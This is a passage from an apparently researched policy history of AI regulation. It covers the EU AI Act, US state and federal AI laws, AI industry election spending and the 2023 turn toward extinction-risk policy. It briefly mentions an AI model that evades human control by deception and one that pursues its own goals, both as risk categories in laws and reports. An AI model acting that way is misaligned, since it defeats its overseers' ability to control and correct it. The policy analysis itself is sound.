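The EU's treaties let it harmonise rules for goods in the single market, but give it no general power to legislate on fundamental rights. The Commission therefore modelled the AI Act on EU laws for toys, lifts and medical devices. Under those laws, a manufacturer checks its product against a list of requirements, keeps the paperwork, attaches a CE mark and may then sell the product anywhere in the EU. Standards bodies write the technical details. The Act applies this scheme to software and sorts uses of AI into four tiers of risk.

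| Tier | Examples | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Scoring citizens on their behaviour; reading employees' emotions at work | Nobody may sell or use it |
| High risk | Software that ranks job applicants, marks exams or helps decide on welfare benefits; AI in medical devices | Risk management, checks on data, records, human oversight and accuracy, all before sale |
| Transparency risk | Chatbots, fake videos | People must be able to find out that AI is involved |
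| Minimal risk | Spam filters | Nothing new |

In the high-risk tier, the experts' principle of fairness became a duty to examine training data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or rights. A company that sells software that ranks job applicants usually certifies its own compliance.

The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in 2021 that product law was poorly suited to such questions. An inspector can check that a lift carries eight people but, as the COMPAS dispute had shown, can't check that a risk score is fair until somebody decides which errors matter more. The Act left much of that decision to standards committees, where company engineers and consultants do most of the work. The draft also gave rejected job applicants no way to complain, because product law deals with manufacturers and inspectors.

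More than 100 civil rights and digital rights groups demanded changes to the EU's draft AI Act in November 2021, and won some of them. The final law lets people complain to an authority and entitles them to an explanation of some decisions. Public bodies, and in some cases banks and insurers, must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system. The groups did worse on policing, where member states insisted on exceptions that let police use live face recognition in public to look for missing people, prevent a terrorist attack or find suspects in serious crimes. Member states also kept national security out of the law.

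### Powerful models enter the law

The 2021 draft based a system's risk on its intended purpose, which left out models that have no particular purpose. A language model can rank job applicants even if its developer never intended that use, and the small company that builds the ranking tool may be unable to inspect the model. The Future of Life Institute, which by then had lobbyists in Brussels, argued in 2021 that the model's developer should carry some of the duties. Slovenia, which chaired the member states' negotiations that autumn, proposed to exempt general-purpose models. France took the chair in 2022 and proposed to include them, months before the release of ChatGPT drew wide attention to them.

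Companies mostly wanted the duties to fall on whoever used a model for a risky purpose. OpenAI told EU officials in 2022 that its GPT-3 model was not in itself high-risk, according to documents obtained by Time magazine. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, Timnit Gebru and other researchers on the ethics side opposed exempting such models, saying this would let large developers pass responsibility to their customers. The safety groups disagreed with them about the danger but wanted the same clause placing duties on developers.

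The most serious resistance came from the governments of France, Germany and Italy, which in November 2023 proposed codes of conduct instead of binding duties for general-purpose models. Mistral, a French developer, had lobbied against strict rules with the help of Cédric O, a former French digital minister who held shares in the company. The Parliament insisted on binding duties, and in December the negotiators agreed on two levels of duties. All developers of general-purpose models must document them, respect copyright and summarise the training data. If a model carries "systemic risk", its developer must also test it, reduce the risks, guard it against theft and report serious incidents.

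The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A common estimate of the operations needed is six times the number of a model's adjustable parameters times the number of text fragments it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters that learns from 10 trillion fragments needs 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. Doubling both numbers gives 2.4 × 10²⁵, which is above it. Computation is a crude proxy for danger, so the Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

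The definition of systemic risk allows several framings because it covers serious effects on health, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A code of practice published in July 2025 gives developers a way to show compliance. Developers who follow it must assess four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They need only consider other risks, including discrimination and other threats to rights. Rights groups had protested against this ranking while the code was being drafted.

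It is hard to say who deserves credit or blame for these rules. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 97 meetings on AI between senior Commission officials and outsiders in 2023, including 84 with industry and 12 with civil society. Despite industry's much greater access, companies failed to keep general-purpose models out of the law. The Future of Life Institute asked for these models to be included before the member states proposed it. But ChatGPT and the ethics researchers also added to the pressure to include them, and the EU might have acted without the institute.

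### Europe postpones the high-risk rules

The AI Act's high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for most uses. By 2025 the standards bodies were behind schedule, so companies had no agreed way to show compliance. The Commission was also under pressure over Europe's weak economic growth. In February it dropped a planned directive that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. In July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act. The Commission proposed a delay in November, which rights groups called a retreat from protections that legislators had recently passed.

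In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to delay the duties until December 2027 for uses such as hiring and welfare, and until August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. They also agreed to ban AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

The delay did not affect the duties on powerful models, which had applied since August 2025. Under the new timetable, developers of these models already had to assess in December 2026 whether people might lose control of them, while makers of hiring software had another year before they had to check for bias. The code of practice for powerful models was ready but the standards for hiring software were not, so the timetable does not necessarily show that legislators thought loss of control was more urgent.

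### Votes on AI in three American states

The United States passed no comparable federal law, so state legislatures made many of the decisions. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) asked why early state AI laws often won votes from both parties and what ended that agreement. They examined four cases from 2019 to 2022, one of which involved two votes.

| Bill | Problem debated | Main duty | Vote |
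|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019: risk scores before trial | Racial bias at first, then secrecy | Open all documents about the tool to the public | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019: AI that reviews video interviews | Privacy and secrecy | Tell applicants and get their consent | Support from both parties |
| Illinois, 2021: amendment to the same law | Racial bias in hiring | Report applicants' race to the state | A small group of Republicans opposed it |
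| Colorado, 2021: insurance pricing | Racial and other discrimination | Insurers test their own systems and report | Party line |
| Colorado, 2022: face recognition | Several, including bias | Pause purchases by police and schools | Republicans split |

The Idaho bill originally required proof that a tool was free of bias. One legislator denied that the tools considered race or nationality, and a lawyer for the state's defence attorneys said cash bail, which risk scores could replace, was the real source of unfairness. The sponsor, Greg Chaney, a Republican, then argued against the tools' secrecy instead, saying that "at a minimum we need to see inside the black box". The legislature removed the bias test and passed the rest. Jeff Clayton of the American Bail Coalition, a trade group for bail insurers, had helped draft the bill. As in California, risk scores threatened the insurers' business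 by letting people leave jail without paying bail.

Jacobson and colleagues list four things that can divide legislators by party: how advocates define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who takes part, and which policy area the issue falls under. In December 2021 they sent a survey on these points to 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states answered.

Similar shares of both parties considered social and ethical risks a major concern, at 76 percent of the Democrats and 70 percent of the Republicans. They differed more on the remedy. Formal regulation was preferred to something looser by 67 percent of Democrats and 38 percent of Republicans. Republicans also ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did among the groups that should be heard. The gap between the parties varied by policy area. About half of each party thought that the risks of personalised recommendations,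 such as those on social media, outweighed the benefits, while 51 percent of Democrats and 18 percent of Republicans thought so about police use of AI.

The response rate was below 2 percent, and the legislators who answered were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. The sample had somewhat too many Republicans but otherwise resembled the legislators as a whole. That resemblance doesn't remove the bias toward people interested in AI. The sample was also so small, with some 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, that a real gap of 15 points between the parties could easily go undetected. The differences over police and formal regulation are large enough to take seriously, but the apparent agreement on ethics might conceal a moderate disagreement.

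### Choosing the policy area

Baumgartner and Jones described how advocates look for a favourable venue, such as a court or a committee. Jacobson and colleagues add that advocates can choose the policy area, a tactic they call "subsystem shopping". A policy subsystem is the set of officials, interest groups and habits of thought around a subject such as insurance or policing. AI had no subsystem of its own, so advocates could attach it to one where the parties got along, or present it as something new.

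In Idaho, an ACLU witness told legislators about a lawsuit over an algorithm the state had used for Medicaid, the public health programme for poor people. The example turned a bill about criminal justice into one about the government's use of AI, and legislators who had resisted it became interested. Colorado's face recognition bill covered schools as well as police, which may have kept it from becoming an ordinary dispute about crime. Some Republicans who had vocally opposed the insurance bill a year earlier voted for this one.

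In the Idaho hearings, a sponsor changed the argument under pressure. It is less clear that advocates in Colorado combined schools and police as a tactic. The two Colorado bills also differed in who testified and whom they regulated. Ten insurance associations and no academics testified on the insurance bill, while six academics spoke for the face recognition bill and two witnesses opposed it, one of them from the face recognition company Clearview AI. The insurance bill placed burdens on private companies, whereas the face recognition bill mainly restrained public bodies. Any of these differences might explain the votes. Jacobson and colleagues studied only bills that passed, so they cannot say how often a partisan dispute killed one.

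They suspected that some of the early agreement was shallow. A Republican could support requiring notice to job applicants because it implied that hiring by AI was acceptable, while a Democrat could support it as a first step towards stricter rules. They expected this agreement to weaken as AI developers, who had lobbied clumsily in these years, became better organised.

### What state committees and federal documents cover

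Many states set up committees to study AI before regulating it. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) found such committees in 31 states and analysed the reports that 18 of them had published. Fifteen of the committees wanted responsible governance and 11 wanted economic growth. Overall, the reports discussed benefits in more depth than risks, and they mentioned no risks in agriculture.

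The researchers also compared the risks in the reports with those in 65 research documents catalogued in MIT's AI Risk Repository.

| Risk | Research documents that mention it | State reports that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 63% | 61% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 50% |
| Lack of transparency | 33% | 50% |
| Concentration of power | 41% | 16% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
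| Loss of human agency | 33% | 5% |
| AI that pursues its own goals | 48% | 0% |

The committees had clearly picked up the ethics framing but not the safety framing. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the catalogue's documents were written to list risks, while the committees also had other subjects to cover. There are also only 18 reports, so each one shifts a percentage by more than five points, but chance does not easily explain the difference between 48 percent and zero.

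Industry was prominent on these committees. Of the 35 outside contributors to New Jersey's report, 19 came from industry and three from civic groups. Migineishvili and colleagues found that the option of slowing or refusing AI adoption was "largely absent" from the reports, which therefore offered little help to a public body asking whether it needed AI at all. New Jersey's committee considered waiting but rejected it because it thought delay would make adoption harder. The researchers can't show that companies caused the omission, since a government that appoints a committee on using AI well has usually already decided to use it.

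MIT has applied the same list of risks to about 1,000 laws, bills and other documents in AGORA, a collection kept by the think tank CSET. A language model rated how well each document covered each risk. Coverage was best for security flaws in AI systems, governance failures, unreliable performance, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. It was worst for the welfare of AI systems, interactions between AI systems, the devaluation of human work and culture, concentration of power, and environmental damage.

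Most of the documents are American and federal, and many are only proposals. The language model also tended to record coverage wherever a text used governance terms, which may partly explain the high rank of "failures of governance". Still, concentration of power and environmental harm received little attention in these documents and in the state reports. MIT suggests that documents favour risks for which legal concepts already exist. An agency can order a security test, but defining compliance with a rule against concentrated power is much harder.

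### Bias laws and frontier-model laws

Colorado then passed a law on discrimination by AI systems already in use, while California and New York passed laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

| Measure | Problem named | Who must act | Main duties | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado AI Act, 2024 | Discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters | Developers and organisations that use the software | Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination; assess impacts; notify people | Replaced in May 2026 before it took effect |
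| Colorado's replacement, 2026 | Important decisions people cannot understand or challenge | The same | Notify people; explain bad outcomes within 30 days; correct wrong data; offer human review | Starts in January 2027 |
| California SB 1047, 2024 | Mass casualties, or damage of at least $500 million | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | Test models; be able to shut them down; hire auditors; withhold models with unreasonable risk | Governor vetoed it |
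| California SB 53, 2025 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Developers of the largest models | Publish safety plans; report serious incidents; protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025 | Similar catastrophes | Developers of the largest models | Publish safety plans; report incidents within 72 hours | Starts in January 2027 |

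Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's 2024 AI law with reservations, and the legislature later postponed it to June 2026. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued to stop the law, and the federal Justice Department joined the challenge. Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026. The state's attorney general had agreed not to enforce the law while a replacement was pending, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

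The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) summarises the new law, which passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6. The law drops the specific duty to prevent discrimination, relying instead on existing civil rights law, and adds rules for dividing fault between developers and users. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and until 2030 companies normally get 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) presents the revision as a shift in focus from the technology to its effects. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which had sued the American AI commission over its records, complained that the revision removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

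The group is right about the requirements. A rejected tenant does gain the chance to correct the data and ask for a person to review the decision. But tenants cannot see other people's results, so they will rarely discover a pattern of discrimination that the impact assessments might have revealed. An Idaho bill about bias similarly lost its bias test and then passed easily as a transparency bill.

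California's SB 1047 came directly from the safety framing. Its sponsors included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. After the bill was amended, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it judged a model by its size and cost and ignored where people used it. He argued that smaller models could be just as dangerous in a hospital or a power grid. His reasoning was close to that behind the EU's original tiers.

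Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and they recommended transparency. SB 53 followed in 2025, with Anthropic's support. New York legislators passed the RAISE Act, which at first forbade the release of models with an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after they agreed to bring it close to California's law. Safety groups had thus put catastrophic risk into the law of two large states, which the state committee reports gave no reason to expect. But they didn't get the power to stop a release, and a developer that publishes a poor safety plan and follows it has largely complied.

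### Washington tries to override the states

Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law. In 2025 the Trump administration backed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but the Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes later attempts to curb state AI laws. In December 2025 the president signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge these laws. Under the order, states with "onerous" laws could also lose some federal broadband money. The order presented a remedy for bias as the source of a different harm, on the grounds that Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to produce false results.

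In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, sought comments on a statement that federal law already overrides conflicting state rules like Colorado's. Sequeira (2026) points out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had already repealed the ban on algorithmic discrimination that the proposal singled out. The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel a state law. None of these federal measures is a statute. CT Mirror's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead* (2026) reports that states were regulating AI more in June 2026 than before the president's warning.

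Only Congress could settle the matter. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft bill that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Obernolte and Trahan's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports, the main subjects of California's and New York's frontier laws. Most of Colorado's duties would be less likely to be overridden, because the bill exempts rules for organisations that use AI.

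In November Trahan called for a federal minimum that states could exceed. If the federal minimum required developers to report an incident within 15 days, a state could keep a stricter 72-hour deadline, and the 15-day deadline would apply in a state with no rule of its own. Both states would have the 15-day deadline if federal law instead set the maximum that states could require. A state that allows 30 days but also requires an independent audit is a harder case, because somebody must decide whether its law is "more protective". The new House, which meets in January 2027 under Democratic control, will have to take up the question.

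### Election money

The AI industry also tried to influence who would write these laws through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on a campaign as long as they don't coordinate with the candidate. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections.

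The larger network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and one set of national rules that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was another large donor. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) adds that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First on condition that it not spend the money on elections, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million.

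The main contest between Leading the Future and Public First was a Democratic congressional primary in New York City in June, in which Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, was a candidate. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge's analysis of federal records gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million, about two fifths of what the two networks spent on primaries. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future had punished a co-author of a frontier-model law without clearly changing how the seat would vote on one.

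The networks became cautious after that. Sledge found that by late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to competitive races in the general election. Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the companies had underestimated public anger about data centres and lost jobs. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

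Democrats won control of Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centres with part of that success. Most Republicans whom either AI network supported lost, but 2026 was a bad year for Republicans generally, so their defeats are weak evidence of the money's effect. On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures, which is more direct evidence of what they disliked. The usual objections to such projects included higher electricity bills and environmental harm, a subject official documents on AI had barely covered.

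## Extinction risk reaches governments, 2022 to 2023

On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that could write essays and computer code for anyone with an internet connection. It had about 100 million monthly users by early 2023. Within a year, 28 countries had signed a declaration about catastrophic harm from AI, and the American president had ordered developers to report on their largest models.

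Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, describe in detail how British policy changed in these months. Their employer, the Centre for the Governance of AI, grew out of Nick Bostrom's institute in Oxford and has received money from Open Philanthropy. Anderljung also promoted the regulation of frontier models in 2023, so the account comes partly from a participant.

### The pause letter

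On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's new GPT-4 for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if they would not. Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the British computer scientist Stuart Russell were among the first thousand or so signatories, and the total later passed 31,000. Few of the early signatures came from the leading AI companies, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023).

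The letter warned about propaganda and lost jobs as well as machines that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Besides the pause, it called for new regulators, tracking of large models and computing centres, watermarks, audits, liability for harm and public money for safety research. Its first footnote cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, the paper that led to Timnit Gebru's departure from Google. Gebru and her co-authors replied that AI's harms were already present and came from the companies deploying it, and that regulators should focus on those companies' conduct.

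No laboratory paused. A week after the letter, the British government published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators and called it "premature" to regulate the models behind chatbots. The government also set aside £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, largely to give Britain "sovereign capabilities" in AI. In Parliament, the Conservative Damian Collins cited the letter and argued that companies should have to show their systems were safe. The Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones called the government's plan "toothless exhortation".

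### May 2023

On 1 May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies most current AI, announced that he had left Google to speak freely about the dangers, and expressed some regret about his life's work. Officials could not dismiss him as an outsider to the technology, as they could Bostrom or Eliezer Yudkowsky. Three days later Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and other chief executives discussed AI at the White House with Vice President Kamala Harris, and President Biden joined them briefly.

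Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023 and proposed that an agency license the most capable models and test them before release. According to the Associated Press (2023), Altman and another witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, wanted a dedicated regulator, preferably an international one. Christina Montgomery of IBM instead wanted rules for particular uses of AI, the approach of the EU's original draft law. The law firm Pillsbury lists the Republican Lindsey Graham and three Democrats among the senators who supported a federal AI agency. Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the hearing, said that Congress had failed to act in time on social media.

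On 24 May, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind met the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Ritchie and colleagues report that they discussed how severe the existential risk was and argued that Britain could lead an international summit.

Six days later all three signed a one-sentence statement, published in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). It called for treating the danger of human extinction from AI as "a global priority" on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed at first, including Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks. The signatories did not include Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta and had shared a Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio.

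Unlike the pause letter, which had proposed a long list of remedies, the new statement proposed none. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told Roose that listing 30 interventions would have diluted the message. A list would also have divided the signatories, since the companies' chief executives were very unlikely to sign a demand for a pause. The comparison with nuclear war still narrowed the choice of remedies, because anyone who accepts it will probably look to heads of government and treaties before consumer protection agencies.

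### Britain changes course

In early June, ten weeks after the white paper, Sunak announced that Britain would hold the first global summit on AI safety. He wanted the country to be the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation". He also chose Ian Hogarth to lead the taskforce. Hogarth was a technology investor who had signed the pause letter and published an essay about slowing the race to build superhuman AI. The taskforce's main job became testing frontier models for dangerous abilities.

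The evidence of a change in framing is unusually clear, since the same prime minister presided over both policies and the documents are dated. It is harder to say who caused the change, because the chief executives' visit, Hinton's resignation, the extinction statement and months of headlines about chatbots all came shortly before the announcement. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) describes policymakers at the time as "in a state of panic".

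Sunak's view of legislation changed much less. In a speech a week before the summit, he said that companies should not be "marking their own homework", but also that Britain would not "rush to regulate". He asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand.

### The Senate forums and Biden's order

In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, promised the White House that they would have outsiders test their models before release, protect the models from theft, and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. They also promised research on bias and privacy. The agreement set no penalties for breaking these promises.

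The Senate's majority leader, Chuck Schumer, held nine closed "AI Insight Forums" between September and December. Musk, Altman and Mark Zuckerberg attended the first, along with civil rights leaders, a union president and the researcher Deborah Raji, who had retested the products audited in *Gender Shades*. Schumer said everyone raised a hand when he asked whether government should play a role in regulating AI. People who wanted bias audits, licences or a single light national standard could all have raised their hands.

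One forum dealt with catastrophic risk, and others covered work, elections, privacy, copyright and national security. Schumer and three colleagues published their conclusions in May 2024. Their main figure was $32 billion a year for civilian AI research, which they took from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. They left most questions of regulation to the Senate's committees.

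On 30 October 2023, Biden issued an executive order, which did not need Congress's approval, requiring developers to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and to share the results of their safety tests. This threshold was ten times the one the EU later adopted, and no known model had reached it at the time. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The order also required owners of very large computing clusters to report them.

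The order defined a dangerous model by three examples: one that helps amateurs make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, one that enables powerful cyberattacks, and one that evades human control by deception. Only the third clearly belongs to the safety framing. The order required the reports under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president direct industry for national defence. Concern about extinction thus entered American policy alongside the security framing, and partly through security laws.

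### Bletchley

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park. Some Conservatives objected to inviting China, but Sunak's team thought an agreement would mean much less without it. China attended and signed the declaration, along with the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union.

In October 2023, *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable of "catastrophic harm"* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) reported on the British effort to get other governments to accept that phrase. Sunak largely succeeded, as the Bletchley Declaration acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The declaration also mentioned bias, privacy and human rights, but not extinction.

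Governments and companies agreed to work together on testing models, and Bengio was to lead an international report on the science. Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, the first government body of its kind. *Ethics and Responsible AI Deployment* (2023) reports that the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced at the summit a separate institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that writes technical standards. Both institutes later changed their names.

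The summit's attention to future dangers was controversial. More than 100 unions, rights groups and academics called the summit a missed opportunity and complained that it had excluded workers and affected communities. In a speech in London on the summit's first day, Harris used the vocabulary of the safety framing to make an argument from the ethics framing. She asked whether it was not "existential" for an old man to lose his health plan because of a faulty algorithm.

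### How far Kingdon's streams explain it

ChatGPT was an unusual focusing event because it drew attention by working well, not by doing damage as an accident does. Somebody still had to explain what the danger was, and Hinton and the two letters did so. No regular statistic could serve as an indicator of extinction risk, so the signatures of eminent scientists took its place.

The British remedies closely fit Kingdon's account of solutions that exist before the problems they are attached to. In 2018 a House of Lords committee proposed a global summit in London on the ethical use of AI. It thought many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality", and it ranked superintelligence well below more mundane risks. In 2023 Britain held a summit to discuss the kind of fears the committee had played down. Britain also funded the taskforce before settling its final purpose.

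Politics helped in Britain as well. Sunak wanted economic growth and a role for Britain outside the EU, and a summit offered that role without threatening growth.

Kingdon's model of separate streams fits Washington less well, because the same people often supplied both the problem and the solution. Altman described the danger, proposed the licence and ran a company that would need one. The model also doesn't easily explain why Congress passed no law, even though in May 2023 it had a widely publicised problem, a proposed remedy and senators of both parties who supported an agency. One could say that political will was too weak, but the only evidence for that is that no law passed.

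### Open Philanthropy and the Horizon fellows

In October 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that one donor, Open Philanthropy, was paying for much of the expertise available to Congress. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) put Open Philanthropy's total spending on preventing harm from future AI at more than $330 million.

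| Recipient | Date | Sum | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | 2019 and 2021 | $55 million and $42 million | Founding and running the think tank |
| Horizon Institute for Public Service | 2022 | Nearly $3 million | Its first group of fellows |
| Center for AI Safety | Late 2022 | $5.2 million | Support for the group that later organised the extinction statement |
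| RAND, a research organisation that advises government | April 2023 | $5.5 million | Research on risks from advanced AI |
| RAND | May 2023 | $10 million | Biosecurity |
| RAND | October 2023 | $10.5 million | Policy training, research on China and other projects |

The last entry comes from the funder's record, Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023). Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, gave Horizon another $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

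Horizon pays people with technical knowledge to work in government for a year or so. Its fellows worked for Schumer's three partners on AI, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, though Young's fellow dealt mainly with biosecurity. Blumenthal's fellow had come directly from OpenAI. Other fellows worked in the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments. A 1970 law permits such arrangements, and older fellowship programmes also rely on it. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight told Politico that Horizon's arrangement was a conflict of interest, because Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

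Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme promoted no particular policy, did not select fellows for their beliefs about AI and did not assign them to offices. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, said it had no active role in choosing or placing the fellows. Politico found a 2022 Open Philanthropy document that invited candidates who shared the organisation's interest in global catastrophic risks but did not require them to hold any particular worldview. The Washington Examiner later counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and noted that some had published criticism of apocalyptic arguments about AI.

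This access was extensive, but it achieved little in the Senate. The three senators with Horizon fellows helped write Schumer's conclusions, which proposed no licences. Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley proposed licences in September 2023, but their proposal never became law. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow had helped, and Blumenthal had heard Altman publicly recommend licences four months before the proposal.

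The case for influence is stronger at RAND. Its president, Jason Matheny, had founded CSET and then worked in Biden's White House. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had worked with Matheny in the White House, sent a licensing plan to several policy groups. He said he had shown it to about 40 congressional staff members, and he asked the groups to keep it off the public internet. RAND explained the request by saying that the plan was not final.

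Ten months after Biden's order, the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) released a letter in which its senior Republican, Ted Cruz, alleged that RAND had an "outsized role" in drafting the order. Cruz cited press reports that RAND staff had supplied text, and claimed that the order included all six recommendations Alstott had made to the Senate in September 2023. In Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force against Trump's AI agenda*, RAND replied that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, but that its researchers had provided expertise when policymakers asked for it. Matheny told staff in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action".

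By its own account, RAND therefore contributed to the order. The match with Alstott's testimony is weaker evidence than Cruz suggested, because Alstott testified only six weeks before Biden signed. Someone already advising the White House could have been recommending measures he knew were in the draft. The order also differed from Alstott's plan by requiring reports where the plan had required licences. White House officials had their own reasons to act. Bruce Reed, one of those officials, said Biden had grown more worried after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI.

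Export controls on chips are another possible case. According to released documents described in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Matheny hired Ben Buchanan from CSET for the White House in 2021. Buchanan became a main architect of the controls. Georgetown University kept paying his salary and the government reimbursed it, so Open Philanthropy was not paying him to make policy. Buchanan said he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior staff. He said he wanted the United States rather than China to lead in AI, which is the competition framing. The American commission had already recommended similar controls.

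### Companies that asked for licences

Critics suspected that Altman wanted licences to keep out rivals. Raji told Politico that only some companies could cope with a licensing regime, so it would entrench existing monopolies. Levine argued that rules for frontier models would burden the richest companies and favour start-ups, whose smaller models the rules would not cover.

Each argument applies to a different competitor. Suppose a licence costs $10 million in tests and paperwork and is required only for models above a computing threshold. A company spending $1 billion on a model pays 1 percent more, and a start-up with small models pays nothing, as Levine said. But a challenger that has raised $100 million to build its first large model pays 10 percent more and has to wait for approval while the established companies keep selling. A licensing law could help small companies and also protect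 the largest ones from new challengers.

That is weak evidence of Altman's motives. He had written in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, long before he had a market to protect. The companies also disagreed about licences. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed them in June 2023 because they looked "like picking winners", and IBM had opposed them at the hearing.

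OpenAI's conduct elsewhere gives the critics more evidence. GeekWire (2023) reported that Altman told senators oversight should focus on the few companies able to train the largest models. But OpenAI had lobbied to keep its existing models out of the EU's high-risk category, and on the day he met Sunak, Altman said the company might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act. He withdrew the remark two days later. Fortune (2025) reported that at a 2025 Senate hearing about beating China, he warned against rules that would leave American AI "slowed down". This record is consistent with OpenAI wanting to regulate future models and spare its current products. It is also consistent, at least until 2025, with Altman honestly thinking the current products were fairly safe.

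### Safety and ethics in OpenAI's vocabulary

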